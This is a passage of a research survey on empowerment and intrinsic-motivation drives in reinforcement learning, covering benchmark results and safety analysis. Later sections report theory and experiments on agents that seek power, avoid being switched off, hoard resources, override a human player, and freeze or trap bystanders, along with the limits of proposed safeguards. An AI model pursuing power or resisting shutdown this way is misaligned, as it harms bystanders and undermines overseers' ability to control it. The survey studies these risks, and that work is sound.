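*URLB*, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), compared eight methods of practising without rewards on more realistic tasks. It used a two-dimensional walker with two legs, a quadruped and a robot arm, all simulated, with four tasks for each. An agent practised for up to 2 million steps without a task and then trained on one of the tasks for 100,000 steps. Laskin and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and expressed the scores as a percentage of what an ordinary agent reached after 2 million steps with the task reward.

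The best methods reached only 40% to 70% across the tasks. When the agents received exact measurements of their bodies, those that started from random weights often did about as well as those that had practiced first. Practice helped more when the agents worked from camera images, presumably because they had already learned to interpret the images.

Three of the methods were forms of curiosity, which rewarded prediction errors or disagreement among several predictors. Two rewarded visiting varied states. The other three, which Laskin and colleagues call competence-based, learned skills. As a group these three did worst, and none had the highest average score on any task.

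This summary leaves out variation among the individual scores. The table gives some of these scores for agents that received exact measurements and practised for only 100,000 steps before training on the task.

| Task | No practice | Disagreement (curiosity) | DIAYN (skills) | APS (skills and varied states) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walk | 748 | 911 | 584 | 731 |
| Quadruped, walk | 229 | 265 | 193 | 664 |
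| Arm, reach top right | 94 | 159 | 59 | 186 |

DIAYN, which rewards skills that a discriminator can recognise from single states, did worse than no practice on 10 of the 12 tasks. APS did better than no practice on 10 of them and had the highest score on the four quadruped tasks. Like DIAYN, APS maximises mutual information between skills and states, but its estimate directly rewards spreading out. The difference in their results is consistent with the complaint that an agent can learn recognisable skills without moving far.

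APS lost its advantage with longer practice. After 2 million steps, its score for reaching to the top right had fallen from 186 to 81, below the 94 of an agent that had never practised. Laskin and colleagues found that longer practice brought no improvement or made later learning worse in 9 of 18 comparisons. They suspected that the fine-tuning was partly responsible, since it continued from the practised weights and may have made poor use of a policy that takes a skill label as input.

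The benchmark is now mostly of historical interest, because all three skill methods predate METRA and the tasks are mostly about moving a body, which suits curiosity. But the benchmark showed that a drive can produce a lot of activity without helping the agent learn a task someone gives it any faster.

### Starting from empowerment

In most work on empowerment, the agent seeks control during the task or instead of doing it. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, used empowerment only to pre-train the agent. They calculated the empowerment of every cell in a grid world, trained a policy with those values as its reward, and then fine-tuned the policy to reach a goal cell. For each of their simpler learning algorithms, they repeated the fine-tuning for every possible goal, which came to 835 runs.

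To avoid choosing a single horizon, they added up the empowerment for all horizons and gave the longer ones less weight:

discounted empowerment(s) = Σₖ λᵏ × (empowerment over k + 1 steps), with λ = 0.95.

On the five-by-five grid from earlier, the centre and the corner tie over eight steps, but the centre has the higher sum because it is ahead at shorter horizons. In the experiments, the results depended considerably on which single horizon was chosen, but little on λ.

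The benefit depended on the learning algorithm:

| Fine-tuning algorithm | Compared with starting from scratch |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE, which repeats actions that led to high rewards | Clearly faster |
| REINFORCE with a baseline that reduces noise | Clearly faster |
| Actor-critic, which also learns to predict rewards | Faster, by a smaller margin |
| PPO, a more elaborate actor-critic method | No clear difference |
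| DQN, which learns the value of each action | Somewhat better |

Schneider and colleagues present these results as learning curves and give no summary numbers for the gains. They say in one place that the DQN agent's final performance improved and in another that the difference was comparatively minor. They explain the pattern by saying that empowerment makes learning less noisy, which matters less for algorithms that already reduce noise.

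That may be so, but the algorithms also faced different problems. The REINFORCE and actor-critic agents received their own position and learned one goal at a time. The PPO and DQN agents received images that also showed the goal, which changed from episode to episode, so they had to learn to find it in the image and move toward it. Practice at seeking empowerment doesn't teach this, because empowerment is the same whatever the goal.

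Schneider and colleagues also tried starting from the mixture of actions that achieves the maximum in the definition of empowerment. They relate this mixture to the starting point that Eysenbach and colleagues proved optimal against an opponent. With an ordinary learning algorithm and average goals, it did better than starting from scratch but worse than starting from the policy that moved to highly empowered cells.

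The experiment is encouraging on a small scale, but the only baseline was an agent with no practice, so it doesn't show that empowerment prepares an agent better than curiosity does, or better than learning to walk to the middle of the grid. Calculating exact empowerment also requires knowing where every action leads. An agent with that knowledge could find the shortest path to any of the 835 goals in the deterministic grid without learning anything.

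The other recent evidence is similarly mixed. For example, the bonus for control that Garg and colleagues tested helped on only some of their tasks. Nobody has yet repeated the 2021 comparison on robots, comparing the best forms of curiosity with an agent that seeks empowered states and then fine-tunes.

### Telling the agent a little about its tasks

A defender of competence drives can reply that most of these failures occur because the agent is told nothing about later tasks, and that a small hint would fix them. If later tasks involve the ball, one can measure control over the ball alone, as in the AntSoccer experiment from *Scaling Empowered Agents*. More generally, Modirshanechi and colleagues suggest measuring how much a skill reveals about the variables that goals will involve.

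A hint about the relevant scale solves the problem with the cup. If tasks depend on the cup's position only to the nearest centimetre, one can add about a centimetre of noise to that position before measuring control. By the earlier formula for normal distributions, moving the cup within a millimetre then counts for roughly 0.007 bits, so the robot has to move it further to gain much reward.

People can also give hints by labelling examples of good and bad behaviour. COLLIE uses these labels to weight the reward for skills, and Luan and colleagues report that it did almost as well on later tasks as a version with ideal guidance. They also prove that, as the number of labels grows, the method's error in judging unlabelled states is at most 2e − 1.5e², where e is the lowest error any method could achieve. If e is 10%, the limit is 18.5%. This limit may not hold with only a handful of labels,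 which is the situation the method is for, so the evidence that a few labels are enough comes from the experiments.

The case of two reliable options against three unreliable ones is harder to fix. Knowing which variables matter doesn't help, because the targets matter equally in both states. The designer would have to replace mutual information with J, averaged over likely rewards. That objective is sensible, but using it is ordinary training on a range of tasks and keeps little of the drive for control.

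A hint can also leave the hiker less prepared. Suppose the hiker has time to learn only two of the eight trails, and 80% of later requests will be for two particular villages. Any two trails give 1 bit of effective empowerment, so a hiker without a hint picks a pair at random and can serve 25% of requests on average. A correct hint raises this to 80%. A hint that names two of the less popular villages lowers it to about 7%, assuming that the other six are equally popular. The case for giving no hint is therefore stronger when the designer is less certain about the later tasks.

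Even with a good hint, an agent learns much of its behavior from the drive. The ant's hint, two coordinates, identified the ball as important but did not specify that the ant should walk to the ball or how to dribble it. Someone who wants the ball in a particular place then has to choose among skills the ant has already learned.

Without any hint about the later task, the drive is still reliable in one situation, when one state's options include all of another's. From the peak, the hiker can reach every village that is reachable from a fork lower down, and others too. Similarly, a standing robot can lie down but may be unable to get up again. If we ignore the time it takes to move, the state with the wider range of options is at least as empowered as the other and at least as good a starting point for every possible task. Salge and colleagues observed that empowerment gives a robot an incentive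 not to get stuck, and we can see the value of that without knowing the later task. The counterexamples all involve options that differ in kind or in size, so which position is better depends on the task.

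## Resource gathering, survival and effects on other agents

Owners usually want a robot to avoid getting stuck, but a reward that encourages this may also give the robot an incentive to avoid being switched off and to keep things that other people want to use.

In a predictable world, an agent's potential empowerment is defined so that it depends only on how many states the agent can reach. An agent that maximises it should therefore avoid steps it can't undo, because they put some states out of reach. It should stay alive, because a dead agent has only one possible future and so has 0 bits of empowerment. It should also gather resources, because a key, a pile of wood or a full battery brings more states within reach. In 2008 Klyubin and colleagues argued that many ordinary pursuits also increase an agent's options. Sugar gives a bacterium more time to reach promising places, status gives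 a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities.

An agent that maximizes expected empowerment may risk its survival, which is only a by-product of that objective. Suppose it can stay in a shelter with 1 bit of empowerment per step, or cross a river that kills it half the time but otherwise leads to a place with 3 bits per step. Crossing gives 1.5 bits per step on average, so the agent should cross.

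### A pole and a world of blocks

Klyubin and colleagues tested the idea on a cart with a hinged pole on top. At each step the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force, and it perceives only the pole's angle, sorted into 101 bins. They calculated empowerment as how much the next ten pushes could affect that angle. Beyond a certain tilt the pole falls whatever the agent does, so empowerment drops to zero. An agent that always chose the push leading to higher empowerment kept the pole balanced, although balancing was not part of the reward.

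A pole that leans to one side while swinging back towards the vertical can have 0.07 bits more empowerment than the upright pole, but the agent could not get into such a state by pushing the cart.

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), Salge, Glackin and Polani let an agent rearrange a three-dimensional block world inspired by Minecraft. In a short forerunner, *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (2013), the agent's changes had given it access to higher parts of the world after 100 steps. That agent had 12 actions and looked 15 steps ahead, which allows about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ action sequences. The 2014 method therefore samples the sequences and counts the different states they end in.

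In a 2014 study by Salge and colleagues, agents with different bodies built recognisably different structures. The researchers compare this to an explorer finding the ruins of Machu Picchu, who could tell from the stairs and doorways that the builders were human. Their agent also dealt with hazards in ways that kept it alive and let it reach more of the world.

Both agents could calculate the results of their actions in advance, so the experiments show which behaviour the reward favours but not whether an agent would learn it. SEE's agents in Crafter, which learned to make tools and dodge enemies, are better evidence that agents can learn such behaviour.

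### Control as a means

An agent may seek control even if its reward has nothing to do with control, because control helps with so many other aims. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made this precise. They define the power of a state s as

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E_R[V*_R(s) − R(s)].

R is a reward function drawn at random, and V*_R(s) is the maximum discounted reward an agent could collect from s under R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can no longer change it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

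If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state that offers an immediate choice between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, and one that offers three has 3/4. The measure resembles J from the previous section, except that the agent can use any policy, not just the skills it has learned.

Their theorem is about optimal policies. Suppose the left branch of a fork leads only to place A, while the right branch leads to a choice between B and C. The agent stays wherever it ends up, and its goal is to maximize its long-run average reward. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three places. Going left is best in the two cases where A has the reward of 3, and going right is best in the other four.

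The argument doesn't depend on these numbers. Whenever going left is best, swapping the rewards of A and B makes going right best, so left can't be best in more arrangements than right. The swap works because the right branch contains a copy of the left branch's options, which is the symmetry condition in the theorem. Under that condition, the larger set of options is best in at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as the smaller set. If the agent discounts the future, the routes have to match as well as the destinations.

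Shutdown is typically a single state that the agent can't leave. If the agent could instead settle in any of 1,000 other states, and all the rewards differ, shutdown is the best outcome in only 1 of 1,001 ways of assigning those rewards to the states. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man. Being caught by a ghost leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible outcomes, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even ones unlike the game's own score.

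Here the agent seeks control as a means to other goals, whereas an agent rewarded for empowerment seeks it as an end. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The second action is best for two-thirds of random reward functions because going to the higher-power state is a detour. An agent rewarded directly for power would take the detour anyway.

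### Does the theorem apply to trained systems?

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that engineers do not choose reward functions at random and that training rarely finds the optimal policy. But they argue that reinforcement learning aims to bring policies closer to optimal, and that even a careful designer may find it hard to write a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends part of the theory to policies within ε of optimal.

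The theorem helps to identify which actions would give a slightly imperfect agent more power, but it doesn't show whether training will produce an agent that takes them. It also assumes a finite world that the agent observes completely. It gives good reason to expect an incentive to gain power, but is much weaker evidence about how any particular system will behave.

The complaint about shuffled rewards mostly does not apply to an agent rewarded for empowerment, because its designer deliberately chose a reward that favours having options. It is still uncertain how well training will maximise that reward.

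### Rewards that run out

Competence drives differ in how long these incentives last. If an agent is rewarded for improving at a skill and its success rate rises from 0.95 to 1, those gains total 0.05 however long it practises, so it would lose very little further reward from that skill by being switched off. An agent rewarded for potential empowerment might receive 3 bits at every step, which makes its future reward worth 300 bits at a discount factor of 0.99. The two totals are in different units and can't be compared, but only the first shrinks with practice.

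A reward for progress can still be unsafe. An agent with a lot left to learn has a reason to keep running and to collect whatever it needs for practice. That reason may never disappear if the world keeps supplying new goals. If the reward uses the absolute value of progress, an agent might even gain reward by letting a skill decline and then relearning it.

The reward in skill discovery doesn't fade either, but the agent earns it by using up its options, not by hoarding them.

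These conclusions follow from the formulas, but nobody appears to have trained a progress-seeking agent and an empowerment-seeking agent in the same world and compared how much they hoard or whether they avoid an off switch. The Crafter experiments with SEE included enemies, but no off switch and no people whose interests the agent could harm.

### Control that someone else wants

When two agents share an environment, each agent's control depends partly on what the other does. Suppose a lamp is on whenever two switches are in different positions, and each agent operates one switch. If the second agent flips its switch at random, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off whatever the first agent does, so the first agent has 0 bits of control. If the second agent leaves its switch alone, the first has 1 bit. Even if the first agent has no use for the light, it therefore gains control by stopping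 the second from flipping its switch.

Agents can sometimes gain control together. Two people with a ladder, for example, may both be able to reach more than either could alone. But many useful things, such as a doorway or a charging point, serve only one agent at a time. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents with long horizons would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. They add that no one yet formally understands whether, when or why seeking power takes power away from other agents.

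### Giving a person more control

A machine could instead earn its reward from a person's control. In the method of Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, the reward is

R = R_original + c × empowerment_human.

R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the person's empowerment. The machine doesn't need to know what the person wants. For example, if a robot controls four doors, one too small for the person and two leading to the same place, it gains nothing by opening the small door or by opening a second door to the same place.

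Du and colleagues first simulated a person hemmed in by blocks that only a robot could move. They compared their method with goal inference, in which the robot guesses the person's destination from their movements. The table shows how often the person reached their destination in 100 trials and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

| What the robot does | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
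|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two wrong candidates | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Treats every space as a possible goal | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference failed when the robot put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no further clue about the goal. Empowerment avoided this problem but took longer, so a robot with a short, reliable list of goals should use goal inference.

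Du and colleagues also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a difficult game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls but could not see the landing site. To save time, the researchers based the copilot's extra reward on a rough substitute for empowerment, the spread of final positions after ten random continuations. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot, compared with 17% with one trained without the extra reward.

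The copilot helped mainly by steadying the craft, but it somewhat reduced the players' control of the side thrusters. Players rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with this copilot and 3.6 with the other, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. When c was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, even if the player wanted to land, because a craft in the air has more possible futures than one on the ground.

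Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use effective empowerment instead. Their assistant maximises

E[Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s₊ | sₜ)],

where aₜ is the person's action and s₊ is a state some random number of steps later. They estimate it by subtracting two learned scores, as EELMA later did for language-model agents. They prove that, with a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees the person a certain average reward. The proof assumes that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, which is as unrealistic here as it was for the guarantee in the previous section.

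Myers and colleagues tested an assistant in the game Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen. It scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3 in three kitchens, while an assistant that acted at random scored 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3. The method of Du and colleagues did worse than the random assistant in all three. The other cook was a program trained to imitate people, and Myers and colleagues did not test the assistant with real people.

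As with language-model agents, effective empowerment is zero wherever a person always takes the same action. An assistant might therefore get more reward by keeping people in situations where they hesitate than by helping them do what they have already decided.

An assistant that maximizes a person's options can act against their wishes, even if it measures those options perfectly. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which such an assistant might discourage because it leaves them fewer choices of holiday. The researchers also warn that reversing the sign of the reward would train an agent to take control away from a chosen person, such as a political opponent.

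### Helping one person at another's expense

Most of this work involves one person and one assistant. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander. On five-by-five grids, a user and a bystander each walked towards a goal that moved whenever they reached it, and an assistant could move the boxes in their way. The assistant was rewarded either for maximising the user's empowerment over three steps or for helping the user reach an inferred goal, and neither reward took the bystander into account.

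Yang and colleagues define the bystander's loss as

D = J_B(random assistant) − J_B(trained assistant),

where J_B is the discounted sum of the bystander's empowerment over an episode. The bystander is disempowered if D is above zero. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each set of abilities, and counted how often this happened:

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Helping with the inferred goal |
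|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistants hindered the bystander in several ways. One that could push boxes but not pull them stayed on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow passage and stood in it. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner, because freeing them never helped the user. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

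The middling percentages are weak evidence of a tendency to harm. The definition implies that any decrease counts, so an assistant with no consistent effect on bystanders could lower their empowerment in about half the layouts by chance. The 96% is much more striking. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and froze the bystander to remove that noise.

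They think the empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to do so because its calculation assumes that the bystander moves at random. If that explanation is right, the 27% may be partly due to a crude estimate. An assistant that correctly predicted how much control the user gains when the bystander stands still might learn to freeze the bystander, as in the lamp example.

An assistant that merely leaves a trapped bystander alone can count as disempowering them when compared with a random assistant, which sometimes frees the bystander by accident. Whether leaving the bystander trapped is a harm depends on what one thinks the assistant owes to people it doesn't work for.

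### Limiting the drive

A designer can limit which variables count towards an agent's measure of control. Ji and colleagues did this with SEE, though to make behaviour more useful rather than safer. Agents for which only the inventory counted still learned to kill enemies. The restriction changes what the agent tries to control, but the agent can still use everything else as a means to that end. Leaving people out of the list of variables would therefore not stop a robot from pushing them aside to reach something on the list.

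A shorter horizon looks promising as a safeguard because it takes less of the surroundings into account, but a designer would have to shorten two horizons in an agent that learns to maximise a discounted sum of empowerment. One is the number of steps over which the agent measures empowerment, and the other is set by the discount factor. If only the first is short, the agent may work for a hundred steps to reach a place that offers a lot of control over the next three. The assistants in the bystander experiments measured empowerment only three steps ahead, with a discount factor of 0.99, and still got in the bystander's way. Nobody seems to have tested shortening both horizons as a safeguard, and the agent might then fail to notice hazards in time.

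Yang and colleagues tested an assistant rewarded for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 new layouts in which people had to fetch a key before entering their goal. An assistant that considered only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer.

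Adding the user's and the bystander's bits together doesn't protect everyone. Giving the user 5 bits and the bystander none produces a higher total than giving the user 3 and the bystander 1. Different weights would change the result, but someone has to choose them, and Yang and colleagues see no objective way to decide whom to favour. The assistant also has to know what each bystander can do, which may be feasible in a shared kitchen but hardly on a busy street.
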